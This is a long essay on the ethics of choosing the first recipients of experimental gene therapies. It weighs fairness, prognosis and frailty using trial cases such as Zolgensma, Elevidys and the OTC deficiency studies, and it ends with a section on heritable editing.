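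The same trial can be a burden for one candidate and an advantage for another. In the invented example of a treatment with a 5% risk of death, the mildly ill adult would lose 3 years on average from that risk and gain 6 if the treatment worked. Joining is therefore worthwhile for the adult only if the chance of success is above 50% (3 ÷ 6). The newborn would lose 0.05 years on average and gain 59, so a chance of about 1 in 1,200 is enough (0.05 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.00085), ignoring the danger of survival in a terrible condition. If the chance of success is between those two figures, the adult would be joining for other people's benefit, while the newborn's parents could reasonably complain if the team turned their baby away.

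### Adults before children

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of medical research, and private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left poor, rural Black men with syphilis untreated so that they could follow the disease, long after an effective treatment was generally available. A US national commission cited both in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. It drew several rules about choosing participants:

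- Researchers need a reason connected with the problem they are studying. They shouldn't choose people for their "easy availability", or because they are in a weak position or easy to manipulate.
- Some classes of people come before others, such as adults before children. Researchers should involve prisoners and some people in institutions only under certain conditions, if at all.
- When a study is risky and offers no therapy, researchers should ask less burdened people first, unless the study concerns the burdened group's own condition.
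- Researchers shouldn't offer promising studies only to patients they favour, or pick only "undesirable" people for risky ones.

The commission based its ranking in the Belmont Report on how well a class of people can bear burdens, and on whether it is right to add to those they already have. This gives some support to the Penn team's choice, since a dying newborn already has a far heavier burden than an adult who manages on pills and a strict diet. But Savulescu could reply that the newborn was better able to bear the added burden because it had so much less to lose. The exception for research on a group's own condition would also have allowed newborns to take part.

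Developers still follow the rule about children where they can. According to BGTC's *Choosing a study population*, a guide for gene therapy developers, programmes for childhood diseases usually collect their first safety data in adults. That is impossible if nobody with the disease reaches adulthood. In *Ethical challenges for a new generation of early-phase pediatric gene therapy trials*, Iyer, Saade and colleagues (2021) count more than 900 gene therapies in development, many of them for rare childhood diseases that severely shorten life. They list the fair selection of participants among the unresolved problems.

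### The last chance

Seven publications in the review by van Kempen and colleagues argue for including gravely ill patients in trials because a trial may be their last chance at a treatment that helps. Three make the same argument for children.

The argument that an early trial gives dying people a last chance depends on the dose. A gene therapy dose too weak to help can still make a patient ineligible for a later one, so joining early may even take away the patient's last chance. Researchers who use this argument to invite dying people should be able to offer them a dose with a realistic prospect of working. If they can't, they may still have a good reason to run the trial, but they aren't offering these patients a last chance.

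Exclusion from trials can also hurt people who never wanted to join one. Van Kempen and colleagues warn that shutting out a whole group by default leaves its members without evidence about whether later treatments are safe for them. If trials exclude children, some child will still be the first to receive the treatment. That may happen years later, after regulators have approved it for adults, with a doctor who isn't collecting data to help other patients.

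So "adults before children" makes more sense as a sequence than as a ban. Treating a few adults first could reveal gross toxicity, and children could follow soon after. How long they should wait depends on how much the disease harms them in the meantime, which varies by country. American gene therapy trials for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, have excluded children because few American children die of it. Munung, Nnodu and colleagues (2023), in *Looking ahead*, question whether that exclusion makes sense in sub-Saharan Africa, since about 30% of untreated children with the disease in Africa die before they are five.

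### Poorer countries as first sites

More than three quarters of the roughly 515,000 babies born with sickle cell disease each year are born in Africa, yet the successful gene therapy trials took place in the United States. Kapiriri, Lavery and colleagues (2011) argue in *The case for conducting first-in-human (phase 0 and phase 1) clinical trials* that the first trials of a product mainly for diseases of low- and middle-income countries should preferably take place in those countries, provided the sites can protect participants and do rigorous science. They thought it made little sense to begin testing a malaria vaccine in the United States, where transmission stopped after the Second World War.

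Part of their case is that results from healthy Americans may mislead, because populations differ in the genes that control how the body breaks down drugs, and gut infections change how people respond to the live polio vaccine. They also think countries learn to run and regulate first trials by doing it. By 2010 a US registry listed 103 phase 1 trials in Africa, none from 1995 to 2000.

Kapiriri and colleagues answer the objection that this is too dangerous by pointing out that the TGN1412 disaster happened in London. But London also had the intensive care that kept all six men alive. A site in any country that can't provide such care isn't ready for a high-risk first trial.

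Oversight is another weakness. Many African countries have no national guidelines for gene therapy trials, according to Munung and colleagues, and South Africa's rules are reportedly contradictory. Foreign regulators don't necessarily make up for this, since the FDA has sometimes not known that early trials were under way abroad. Investigators may also struggle to tell which symptoms the treatment caused in places where many people have undiagnosed illnesses.

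Some of the attractions of these sites are also grounds for suspicion. One publication that van Kempen and colleagues reviewed mentions lower costs and faster recruitment, which is uncomfortably close to "easy availability". It also mentions that patients there are more likely to be untreated, which gives clearer results, but many of them are untreated because they couldn't get or afford treatment.

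The formula for expected harm has the same flaw. Suppose a child with sickle cell disease could expect to live 40 more good years with basic care and 20 without it. A 5% risk of death then takes away an average of 2 good years with basic care and 1 without it, so the same trial looks half as harmful where health care is worse. Hydroxyurea, a standard drug for the disease, costs between $16.50 and $54.60 a month in the African countries where it is available, which is more than many families can pay. A gene therapy costs $1.5 million or more per patient in rich countries, enough to buy about 2,300 years of hydroxyurea at the higher price. A sponsor that can bring a gene therapy to these children can also bring them hydroxyurea. Reviewers should therefore measure harm against the life a child would have with basic care, and reject the trial if it is acceptable only because that care is missing.

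Sponsors owe participants at least basic care. Munung and colleagues want study teams to commit to long-term follow-up and to tell participants what care they will get if the trial stops early. These commitments matter more for an irreversible treatment, because the new gene stays in the patient even if the company leaves the country. Kapiriri and colleagues also adopt a test from the philosopher Alex London and Kimmelman, who ask that research help the host country's health system meet urgent needs.

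A trial of an intervention the host country could never afford would be hard to justify as fair. Estimates in South Africa suggest that gene therapy for HIV would cost more than lifelong treatment with the usual drugs. Host countries should settle prices, or plans for local manufacture, before the first participant receives anything, because they will have much less bargaining power afterwards. The Global Gene Therapy Initiative, which set a goal in *Towards access for all* of introducing phase 1 trials in Uganda and India by 2024, includes affordability among its aims.

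### A hundred free doses

When more people want early access to a treatment than can have it, someone has to choose among them. AveXis, owned by Novartis, faced this problem with Zolgensma, a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). SMA is an inherited muscle-wasting disease that affects about 1 in 10,000 births. The company had only one licensed factory, which limited supply. The children it had to choose among lived in countries where regulators had not yet approved Zolgensma. They would not be the first people to receive it, because it was already approved in the United States, at a price of $2.1 million.

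AveXis' *AVXS-101 Managed Access Program* (2020) describes a lottery for up to 100 free doses in 2020. Doctors applied on behalf of children under two. Every two weeks a third party drew recipients without knowing the children's identities, and those not chosen entered the next draw if they were still eligible. In a later statement, AveXis (2020) said it had considered giving priority to children with no other option, the youngest, those about to become too old, or the earliest applicants. It chose a lottery because it didn't want to rank one child's life or likely benefit above another's.

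Many people disliked the lottery. Fierce Pharma reported that TreatSMA, a British patient group, was "yet to be convinced" that it was a suitable way to meet the need. Critics quoted by Pink Sheet, a trade publication, accused the company of avoiding hard decisions about who should be treated. According to Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program*, most of the criticism came from Europe, while countries in Latin America and Asia were far more receptive.

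The critics had a good point about who was in the draw. At first, a child who could get another treatment had the same chance as one who couldn't. Suppose 100 children apply for 20 doses, and 40 of them have no alternative. A draw among all 100 gives each child a 20% chance, while a draw among only those 40 gives each of them a 50% chance. In July 2020 AveXis began requiring doctors to confirm that their patient had no access to an available alternative or wasn't medically eligible for one. It kept the lottery for the remaining children, which seems right because they had similar claims.

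Repeated draws also strongly favour families who get an early diagnosis, even when each draw is fair. Suppose each draw gives every child a 5% chance. A child who enters at six months old can take part in about 39 draws before turning two and has an 86% chance of winning one of them (1 − 0.95³⁹). A child who enters at 23 months gets two draws and has a chance of about 10%. A company could correct for this by giving older children more tickets, though it might decide not to if younger children benefit more.

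A queue strengthens this bias because it favours families whose doctors hear of the scheme first and fill in the forms quickly. Even AveXis's lottery was open only to children who had a doctor to apply for them, a trained treatment centre and permission from their national regulator. Novartis says the programme eventually treated nearly 300 children from 40 countries.

First trials also have reason to select people who are likely to complete the follow-up, because data are lost when a participant drops out. Some authors would therefore exclude people with a history of missing treatment or with nobody to care for them. Applied strictly, this rule favours people with money, free time and helpful relatives. Researchers should first find out whether paying for travel, lodging or a carer would solve the problem, and exclude only those who still couldn't complete the follow-up. Losing participants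 matters less when a company is giving away an approved treatment, because the trial data already exist.

### Access outside trials

In the United States, seriously ill people can get unapproved drugs outside a trial in two main ways. The older route, expanded access, requires the FDA's permission. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 removed that requirement for people with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. Under the Act, the drug must have completed a phase 1 trial. Neither route obliges a company to supply the drug.

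The FDA rarely refused the permission that the Act made unnecessary. According to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests for expanded access in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, said that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse. The White House produced no evidence for President Trump's claim that the Act saved thousands of lives. Companies supplied only 21 drugs under the Act through 2024, and the FDA doesn't have to publish how many patients received them. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use right to try.

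The FDA's involvement can also protect patients. Alison Bateman-House, who studies early access at New York University, points out that the agency sees confidential results from other trials and can ask for changes to a treatment plan. A patient's doctor may not know that those results exist.

Other people learn very little about what happens to these patients. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* shows that the agency did not use clinical outcomes in its review of any of the 21 drugs. The reporting rule the FDA proposed would not require companies to look actively for serious side effects, according to Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 10 of 100 recipients and doctors happen to report two of them. The next patient will hear that the risk is 2% instead of 10%.

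This matters more as the laws spread to gene therapies made for one person. Deseret News (2026) lists 18 states with laws on individualised treatments and describes a similar federal bill. Colorado General Assembly's *Patient Access to Experimental Treatments* notes that the state's original 2014 law had no reporting requirements, and that a 2025 law extended it to treatments based on a patient's own genetic profile. Each patient who gets such a treatment is its first recipient and may be its only one. But different patients' treatments can share a vector or an editing method, so one patient's injury could reveal a risk to later patients.

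Montana has gone further with its legislature's *SB 535* (2025), a law that created licences for experimental treatment centres. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks it could open the way to preventive and longevity treatments as well as drugs for rare diseases. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, access is in theory open to anyone who gives informed consent and can pay.

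A supporter could say that this reverses the history of the hospital wards, since the rich would now take the first risks and everyone else could benefit from the results. The argument has some merit, but only if somebody records and publishes those results. The arrangement also does nothing for a dying person who can't pay, and it may attract healthy people, who have the most to lose.

### A limit or a ranking

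Few scholars have tried to rank whole classes of participants. The encyclopedia entry *Research Policy* names Jonas as an exception, but his ranking depends on participants' understanding and freedom, and has little to do with how much of the burden they have already borne. Even "adults before children" is easier to justify by consent than by fairness.

Suppose two groups of adults have the same disease, understand a trial equally well, would lose equally little and would teach researchers equally much, but one group supplied all the volunteers for the last three dangerous trials. Fairness clearly favours asking the other group this time. But if members of that other group would each lose 3 years of life on average, and members of the overused group only 0.05, sparing the overused group would mean losing almost 3 more years of life per participant. Few people would call that a fair exchange.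 So fairness can decide between candidates who are close on other grounds, but it is a poor reason to accept a much larger loss.

Fairness is much firmer about what researchers may not do. They may not recruit people because they are poor and nearby, or test a treatment on a population that will never be able to buy it, even if doing so yields good data. At Penn, fairness would have allowed the researchers to choose either the adults or the newborns, since both had the disease and people like them stood to gain from a cure. It would have ruled out infusing the vector into prisoners who had no connection with the disease, even if they had been willing and the results had been cleaner.

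## Do the sickest recipients really face less harm? Evidence from gene therapy

Two people given the same gene therapy can run very different risks, partly because of how ill they are. When Savulescu argued for starting with newborns at Penn, he compared two patients who had the same risk of dying and differed only in how much they would lose. But a damaged liver tolerates a large dose of virus poorly, and muscle that has turned into fat and scar tissue can't use a new gene. If the people with the least to lose are also the most likely to be hurt and the least likely to benefit, researchers may be wrong to treat them first.

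"Sick" can mean that a person has a severe prognosis, with little good life ahead without treatment, or that they are frail, with a body less able to survive the treatment or respond to it. The two often go together, but a week-old baby can carry a lethal gene defect and still be in good health, and a man of 80 can be frail while existing drugs control his disease. Gene therapy trials since 2014 include enough patients of each kind for a rough comparison.

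### Infants with spinal muscular atrophy

The best-known success of starting with patients who have a lethal form of a disease is the first trial of Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), which began in Ohio in 2014. About 60% of people with SMA have type 1, which appears before six months of age. Without treatment, these children never sit up, and most die before they are two. People with type 3 can walk, at least for some years, and a few milder cases begin in adulthood. So the investigators could have started with consenting adults, as the Penn team did.

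The gene therapy trial for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) enrolled infants with type 1. Petra Kaufmann, a vice president of the developer, AveXis, told a workshop that type 1 was the strongest candidate because it was so severe and so often fatal (National Academies, *Exploring Novel Clinical Trial Designs for Gene-Based Therapies*, 2020). The infants also did not have to forgo an approved drug, because the FDA approved the first one for SMA in December 2016, a year after the last infant had enrolled.

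Fifteen infants received a single infusion, three at a low dose and twelve at a dose three times as high. At 20 months of age, all fifteen were alive without permanent ventilation, compared with 8% of untreated infants in an earlier study. Eleven of the twelve given the higher dose sat unaided for at least five seconds, and two walked. No infant in the comparison studies had done either.

The trial had no control group, and Richard Finkel, a neurologist at the same workshop, pointed out that better breathing and feeding support had improved survival in SMA well before there were any drugs. But better care could hardly explain this result. Even if it had raised each infant's chance of reaching 20 months without permanent ventilation from 8% to 50%, all fifteen would reach that point in only about one in 33,000 trials (0.5¹⁵).

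The same fifteen infants are much weaker evidence about safety. If none of fifteen recipients dies from a treatment, the 95% upper limit on the risk of death is still 18%. The first infant's liver enzymes rose to 31 times the normal limit, so the team gave the other fourteen a steroid, starting the day before the infusion. These later recipients benefited from what happened to the first, but the steroid didn't remove the danger. In 2022 Novartis reported that two children had died of liver failure after receiving Zolgensma, out of roughly 2,300 treated by then. Reviewers still disagree about how to describe this risk. *Therapeutic strategies for spinal muscular atrophy* calls the toxicity minimal, while *Gene Therapy for Spinal Muscular Atrophy (SMA)* lists liver damage as a major side effect.

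The Ohio team chose infants with a terrible prognosis but left out the frailest. *Recombinant Adeno-Associated Virus Serotype 9 Gene Therapy in Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that infants could not join if they breathed through a tube in the windpipe or needed a ventilator for more than 16 hours a day. Of the infants given the higher dose, only the oldest, treated at almost eight months, never sat. The two who walked had relatives with SMA, which probably led doctors to diagnose them early.

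The three infants on the low dose gained no motor milestones. They were older on average than the others, and all three already needed help with breathing and feeding, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the dose.

Later trials of the same treatment give a better idea of how much the infants' condition matters. *Onasemnogene abeparvovec for presymptomatic infants with two copies of SMN2* reports on 14 babies whose genes predicted type 1 and who received the treatment by six weeks of age, before they had symptoms. *Transforming Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a trial of 33 infants who already had symptoms, more than a quarter of them on breathing support. One of the 33 died of the disease, and the main analysis excluded another because of the child's age at treatment.

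| Infants treated | Condition at treatment | How many sat unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in the presymptomatic trial | No symptoms | 14 of 14, for at least 30 seconds, by 18 months |
| 12 on the higher dose in the first trial | Symptoms, with 2 on breathing support | 9 of 12, for at least 30 seconds, by their last visit |
| 32 analysed in the later trial | Symptoms, with over a quarter on breathing support | 14 of 32, for at least 10 seconds, by 18 months |

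The trials used different tests at different ages, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the infants in the bottom row took the easiest sitting test and still did worst. All the children had roughly the same prognosis without treatment, and those who were still in good condition gained the most.

### The newborns whom Penn passed over

Twenty-five years after Gelsinger's death, the company iECURE started a first-in-human trial in babies with severe OTC deficiency, the group that the Penn investigators had decided not to enrol. The treatment, ECUR-506, uses a method that came out of Wilson's programme at Penn. It relies on two adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which are smaller than the adenovirus Gelsinger received and generally provoke less inflammation. One carries an enzyme that cuts the DNA of liver cells at a chosen place, and the other carries a working OTC gene to insert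 there. Insertion matters because a baby's growing liver would soon lose a gene that stayed outside the chromosomes.

The trial treats babies who have been stabilised rather than babies in crisis, so it doesn't simply reverse the choice made at Penn. iECURE (2026) describes a design in which boys up to seven months old at screening go through a stabilisation period before doctors check again that they are fit to receive the dose. The registry entry, *An Open-label Study to Investigate ECUR-506 in Male Babies* (2024), gives an upper age limit of nine months. The first boy was six and a half months old, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *iECURE gene therapy data suggests partial restoration of functional OTC*. Waiting also addresses much of Caplan's worry about consent, because parents have months to learn about the disease before they decide.

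In May 2026 iECURE reported that that first boy had gone 18 months without a dangerous rise in ammonia and no longer needed the standard treatments. By August the company had treated nine infants at three doses. MyChesCo's *iECURE Gene Therapy Cuts Severe Metabolic Crises in Trial* reports that the rate of crises among the three infants on the lowest dose fell by 74% after treatment. Some infants had raised liver enzymes. One infant died, and iECURE reported the death as unrelated to the treatment.

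These results are encouraging but much harder to interpret than those for SMA, because crises come and go. Suppose a baby has one crisis at birth and another at three months, then receives a treatment at six months that does nothing. The rate before treatment is four crises a year. If the baby has two more over the next twelve months, the rate has halved. Babies with this disease are usually diagnosed because of a crisis, so counting that first one would make almost any later period look better. iECURE reported in May that 71% of the first seven infants, across all three doses, had had no crisis since treatment, but this figure is also hard to interpret because doctors had been watching the most recently treated infants for only a short time.

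KJ Muldoon's disease, CPS1 deficiency, blocks the step just before OTC in the body's disposal of ammonia. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* puts mortality in early infancy at about 50% even with intensive care. A team in Philadelphia took about six months to make a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA, to correct one of his two faulty copies of the gene. They packed it in fatty particles instead of a virus. The immune system is less likely to block a second dose of these particles, so the doctors could give him a very small first dose at seven months old, more a month later, and then a third infusion.

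In the weeks after the first infusion, he was able to eat more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of one of his drugs. He went home about two months after the second infusion, according to a report relayed by the Center for Genetics and Society. Nobody measured how many of his liver cells the editor had changed, because a biopsy would have been risky for him, so the evidence that it worked is indirect. Like the OTC infants, he had a very poor outlook but was stable enough in hospital to wait for the treatment. He also had the advantage of receiving it in small steps, unlike a patient given a single large dose of virus.

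### Four deaths in boys on ventilators

X-linked myotubular myopathy leaves boys with extremely weak muscles from birth. Around half die in their first 18 months, and most of the others need a ventilator. On the least-to-lose view, they were excellent candidates for a first trial. Between 2017 and 2021, investigators gave 24 boys a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. Seven received a lower dose, and 17 received a dose nearly three times as high.

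Many of the boys improved greatly, and some came off their ventilators altogether. But in 2020 three boys on the higher dose died after developing liver failure. The FDA stopped the trial and later allowed it to resume at the lower dose. In September 2021 a fourth boy died after receiving that dose.

The developer, Audentes, said that the boys who became ill in 2020 were among the older and heavier ones and had signs of earlier liver disease. Doctors had thought of the condition mainly as a muscle disease, and only later learned how often it affects the liver and the flow of bile. The boys who died were vulnerable to this treatment because of their livers. Their weak muscles were a poor guide to the danger, since the boys who came off ventilators had weak muscles too.

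Being older may also have meant they had more to lose. A boy who has reached four or five with this disease has survived the most dangerous period, so he probably has more years left than a newborn with the same diagnosis.

The deaths don't establish that the higher dose was the cause. Three of the 17 boys given the higher dose died (18%), as did one of the 7 given the lower dose (14%). Age, weight, total dose and liver disease were also correlated, and four deaths are too few to separate their effects. Even without knowing the exact cause, doctors can examine the liver carefully before treating anyone and avoid assuming that a patient who is weak in one respect is equally weak in all of them.

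### Duchenne patients who could no longer walk

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. They usually lose the ability to walk by about 12 and later develop heart and breathing problems. Elevidys, made by Sarepta, uses an AAV to deliver a shortened dystrophin gene. In June 2023 the FDA approved it for boys of four and five who could still walk, and a year later it extended approval to older patients, including those who couldn't walk. By then the main trial, in 125 boys aged four to seven, had missed its primary goal, which was better scores on a movement scale. The evidence for patients who could no longer walk was even weaker and was based largely on how much of the shortened protein their muscles made.

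Two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a 16-year-old in March 2025 and a 15-year-old in June. After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. A 51-year-old man with a different muscular dystrophy also died of liver failure that summer, in a trial of another Sarepta treatment that used the same virus. In November 2025 the FDA restricted Elevidys to people aged four and over who can walk, added its most prominent type of warning for liver failure, and required a further safety study of about 200 patients.

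By June 2025 roughly 900 people had received Elevidys, about 140 of whom could no longer walk. Both deaths from liver failure were in this smaller group. If everyone faced the same risk, the chance of that would be only about 2% ((140 ÷ 900)² ≈ 0.024). This is fair evidence of a real difference, but two deaths is a small number, and people tend to calculate a pattern's probability only after noticing it.

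Losing the ability to walk doesn't by itself damage the liver. The most likely explanation is that patients who can no longer walk are older and heavier, and doctors set the dose by weight. The SMA infants on the higher dose weighed 5.7 kilograms on average and got about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ virus particles each. A 50-kilogram teenager would get about 6.7 × 10¹⁵ at the Elevidys dose, roughly six times as many. The teenager's liver is larger, but it makes up a smaller share of body weight, so each gram of it may be exposed to more virus. These comparisons between products are rough, because laboratories count particles in different ways.

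In October 2022 Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old with advanced Duchenne, became the first and only person to receive a treatment made for his mutation. A charity founded by his brother had spent several years developing it. The treatment used a modified form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, carried by a large dose of the virus AAV, to switch on another version of dystrophin without cutting his DNA. His heart and lungs failed within a week, and he died eight days after the infusion. The doctors who studied his death concluded that his immune system had reacted to the virus itself, and found very little sign that the new gene had become active in his liver.

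Horgan was an adult who could consent, and his disease would have killed him, so the first two arguments about who should go first supported treating him. The treatment was made only for him, so nobody could have chosen a stronger patient, and the only choice was when to give it. The team that treated Muldoon, a baby whose disease was under some control, took about six months. Horgan's treatment took years to develop, and his disease kept damaging his heart and lungs during that time. His case may therefore show the harm from delay as much as the danger of going first.

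Other Duchenne trials suggest that advanced disease doesn't explain all of the harm. Two boys died after receiving a similar gene therapy from Pfizer. One was a teenager who could no longer walk, but the other was in a trial for children aged two and three. He died suddenly in 2024, about a year after his infusion.

### A patient in his eighties with other drugs to choose from

In transthyretin amyloidosis, a protein made in the liver misfolds and builds up in the heart or nerves. Intellia's treatment, nex-z, uses CRISPR to disable the gene for that protein. In early trials, one infusion cut the amount of the protein in patients' blood by around 90%, and the company went on to two large trials.

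On 30 September 2025 a man in his eighties received the treatment in the heart trial. By 24 October he had severe liver injury, and he died on 5 November. Intellia paused dosing and the FDA put both trials on hold. In January 2026 the agency allowed the smaller trial, in patients with nerve damage, to resume.

More than 450 people had already received nex-z when this patient died, so this was not a first-in-human trial. One death among 450 is about 0.2%, a low rate for such a serious disease, but that risk should be weighed against what nex-z adds to the other drugs patients could have taken. Some of those drugs suppress the same protein by about 80% or more with an injection every few months, and a doctor can stop them if something goes wrong. Compared with them, nex-z may mostly offer greater convenience and a somewhat larger fall in the protein.

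Suppose the man had five good years ahead with the existing drugs. A 0.2% risk of death would shorten his life by 0.01 years on average, or less than four days. Many people might accept that small loss to avoid a lifetime of injections. But if frailty made his own risk 4%, the average loss would be 0.2 years, or more than ten weeks, and convenience would no longer be a good reason to accept it. The average risk in a large trial can hide such differences between patients. Age probably made his liver injury harder to survive, though nobody has shown that it caused the injury.

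### Adults before children in a treatment for blindness

Adults rightly went first in the trials that led to Luxturna, a gene therapy for people whose retinas fail because of faults in the RPE65 gene. Affected children see very poorly, especially in dim light, and gradually lose what sight they have as cells in the retina die. In 2007, researchers in London and Philadelphia began injecting a virus carrying a working copy of the gene beneath the retina. The first three patients in Philadelphia were between 19 and 26, and surgeons treated only each patient's worse eye.

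When the Philadelphia team extended the trial to 12 people aged 8 to 44, the children improved the most. Adults had fewer living cells for the new gene to rescue. A later controlled trial included patients as young as four and tested whether they could find their way through an obstacle course. Of the 20 treated patients who completed the test, 13 could do so in the dimmest light used, compared with none of the untreated patients. The FDA approved the treatment in 2017 for people who still have enough living cells in the retina.

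So the adults stood to benefit less than the children, but they were still reasonable people to start with. They could consent, had little useful sight to lose in the treated eye, and would still have the other eye if something went wrong. One of the first three developed a small hole in the retina. The children could wait a year or two because their disease was slow and wouldn't kill them. If researchers had started with adults when testing a treatment for SMA type 1, almost every infant with the disease when the adult trial began would have died or been on permanent ventilation before it finished.

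Starting with adults can also mislead researchers about how well a treatment works. If the Philadelphia team had treated only people in their forties, it might have given up on a treatment that could greatly help an eight-year-old. At the National Academies workshop, Finkel therefore questioned the custom of testing adults first, saying there are persuasive arguments for starting with children when early treatment is known to make a difference.

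### How frailty changes the expected harm

A severe prognosis reduces expected harm by lowering the baseline, so the recipient has less to lose. Frailty increases expected harm by making a bad outcome more likely. Whether the sickest recipients face less expected harm depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one boy with Duchenne can walk, has 20 good years ahead and faces a 0.5% risk of dying from the treatment. Another boy with Duchenne can't walk, has 10 good years ahead and faces a 2% risk.

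- The boy who can walk would lose 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 years on average.
- The boy who can't would lose 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 years on average.

The second boy has half as much to lose, but his risk is four times as high, so his expected harm is twice as great. In general, when death is the only harm, the frailer candidate has the greater expected harm if frailty raises their risk by a larger factor than it reduces their remaining years.

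Frailty matters less when the patients' prognoses differ greatly. In the earlier comparison of a newborn and an adult, Savulescu's ranking held even if the treatment was certain to kill the newborn, at least when harm is measured by life lost. The ranking is much less secure between two patients at different stages of the same disease, a choice researchers face more often.

Frailty also reduces the possible benefit, since a new gene can't help cells that the disease has already destroyed. If two candidates have the same prognosis, the one in better condition will usually have a lower risk and a higher chance of success.

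| | In good enough condition for the treatment | Frail in a way that matters for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe prognosis** | SMA infants treated early, the stabilised OTC infants, Muldoon | The myopathy boys with liver disease, Horgan |
| **Less severe, or other treatments available** | The first adults given Luxturna | Probably the man who died in Intellia's trial |

The cases fit best in the top-left box, which contains the successes in lethal diseases. People in the top-right box had the same kind of claim to go first, but their physical condition gave them much worse odds. The Duchenne teenagers who died after Elevidys probably belong in the top-right box too, although nobody has established what made their livers vulnerable.

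Other diseases show a similar pattern. Jennifer Puck told the same National Academies workshop that infants with severe combined immunodeficiency are less likely to survive if they have an infection when they receive gene therapy. In a group of Navajo children with one form of the disease, those diagnosed early because of an affected sibling did better after a bone marrow transplant than those diagnosed because of an infection. All of these infants would have died without treatment, so the difference in outcomes came from infection rather than the underlying prognosis.

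Researchers testing gene therapy for sickle cell disease have excluded children in the United States. They have also excluded patients with serious organ damage, who might not survive the high-dose chemotherapy that the treatment includes. That leaves adults who are ill enough to have a good reason to accept the risk but could still get through the chemotherapy.

### Cases that reach the public

These successes and deaths are not a fair sample, so adding them up would not give a reliable success rate. Muldoon's case became known around the world because his treatment seemed to work. Suppose 20 teams each make a treatment for one patient. Four patients improve, two die and fourteen see no change. If the teams publish all four successes, one of the deaths and two of the fourteen cases with no change, a reader will see four successes in seven cases, or 57%, when the true rate is 20%.

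Companies may also delay bad news. Sarepta did not mention the 51-year-old's death when it announced a restructuring and a planned liver warning in July 2025, and confirmed it after press reports. Nearly all the results for the OTC infants come from the treatment's maker, which has chosen the groups and periods to report. The planned follow-up to 15 years may be more informative than anything known now, because a treatment that inserts a gene into chromosomes could cause late harm, as the retrovirus did in the boys with SCID-X1.

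Gene therapy's successes are a poor guide to what someone entering an early trial can expect. At the workshop, Kimmelman gave an unpublished estimate that about 1 in 70 patients in phase 1 trials receive a drug at a dose that the FDA later approves for their disease, while 10 to 15% have a severe or life-threatening adverse event. By that estimate, a participant is roughly seven to ten times as likely to have such an event as to receive a drug and dose that are later approved. He allowed for exceptions when researchers understand the mechanism in unusual detail, or have already used a very similar vector safely in another genetic disease. SMA was an exception of the first kind, because scientists knew exactly which protein was missing and, by replacing it, had kept severely affected mice alive for more than 250 days instead of 15.

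Comparing treated patients with past patients works only if both groups would have followed the same course without treatment. Finkel described some young children with SMA who improved while taking valproic acid, apparently because of natural variation in the disease rather than the drug. Survival in type 1 SMA is so poor that chance could not plausibly explain the first Zolgensma result. But to show that a treatment caused a change in the number of ammonia crises, or a change of a few points on a Duchenne movement scale, researchers need a control group or many more patients.

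### Treating people before they become frail

Newborn screening can find babies who have a severe prognosis but aren't yet frail. On the evidence from SMA, they would gain the most from a treatment that works. It is less obvious that they should also be the *first* to receive an untested one, because the prognosis for a baby without symptoms is only as reliable as the genetic test.

The genetic test for SMA is very good. An infant with the relevant gene deletions and two copies of the backup gene has a 97% chance of developing type 1. Suppose babies with type 1 have one good year and the other 3% have 60. Without treatment, the average is then 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 60, or about 2.8 good years, so with a treatment that has a 5% risk of death, babies would lose 0.14 years on average. That is more than the 0.05 years for a baby who certainly has one year left, but still small.

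If a test were right only 70% of the time, the average baseline would be 18.7 years and the expected harm 0.94 years, almost seven times as much. Researchers would be risking the lives of many babies who were never going to be seriously ill. John Tisdale, who runs sickle cell trials at the US National Institutes of Health, said at the workshop that his field isn't ready to treat people before they have symptoms. He wants to measure the benefit first in patients whose balance of risk already favours treatment, and to make the procedure safer.

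When the prediction is that uncertain, it makes more sense to start with infants whose first symptoms have confirmed the diagnosis, and to treat them within weeks, before they need a ventilator or have liver damage. The Ohio trial did roughly this, and the trial in babies without symptoms followed.

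## First uses of heritable changes: when the recipient does not yet exist

The babies in the Zolgensma trials were already alive when doctors treated them. Without the infusion, each would have lived with the disease for a while, so parents and doctors could compare two futures for the same child. Heritable editing starts earlier, with a fertilised egg or an embryo of a few cells, usually in a laboratory dish. If the parents decide against it, they probably won't have a sick child instead. They might choose another embryo, use donated eggs or sperm, adopt, or have no child.

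With heritable changes, it is much harder to say who has least to lose, because there is no patient yet. The person who will live with the result also can't consent, and their descendants may inherit any mistake.

Suppose an editing tool accidentally changes one of the two copies of a gene, and everyone who carries the change loses two good years of life on average. Each of the edited child's children has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If everyone in the family has two children, there will be one carrier per generation on average, so the family will lose ten years over five generations. Reviewers who considered only the first child would miss eight of those years. Descendants can also inherit a successful correction, and they could use embryo testing to avoid a known error. But finding the error may take a long time. If people have children at about 30, researchers would wait 30 years to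 see the first child's children, who could refuse to be studied.

### Harm compared with what?

In 2019 two US national academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission to work out how a country could responsibly begin heritable editing if it chose to allow it. The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies, 2020), defines harm in a footnote by comparing the health of a person born after editing with the health that person could have expected if doctors had transferred the same embryo to the womb unedited. The commission admitted that this comparison raises "some philosophical questions".

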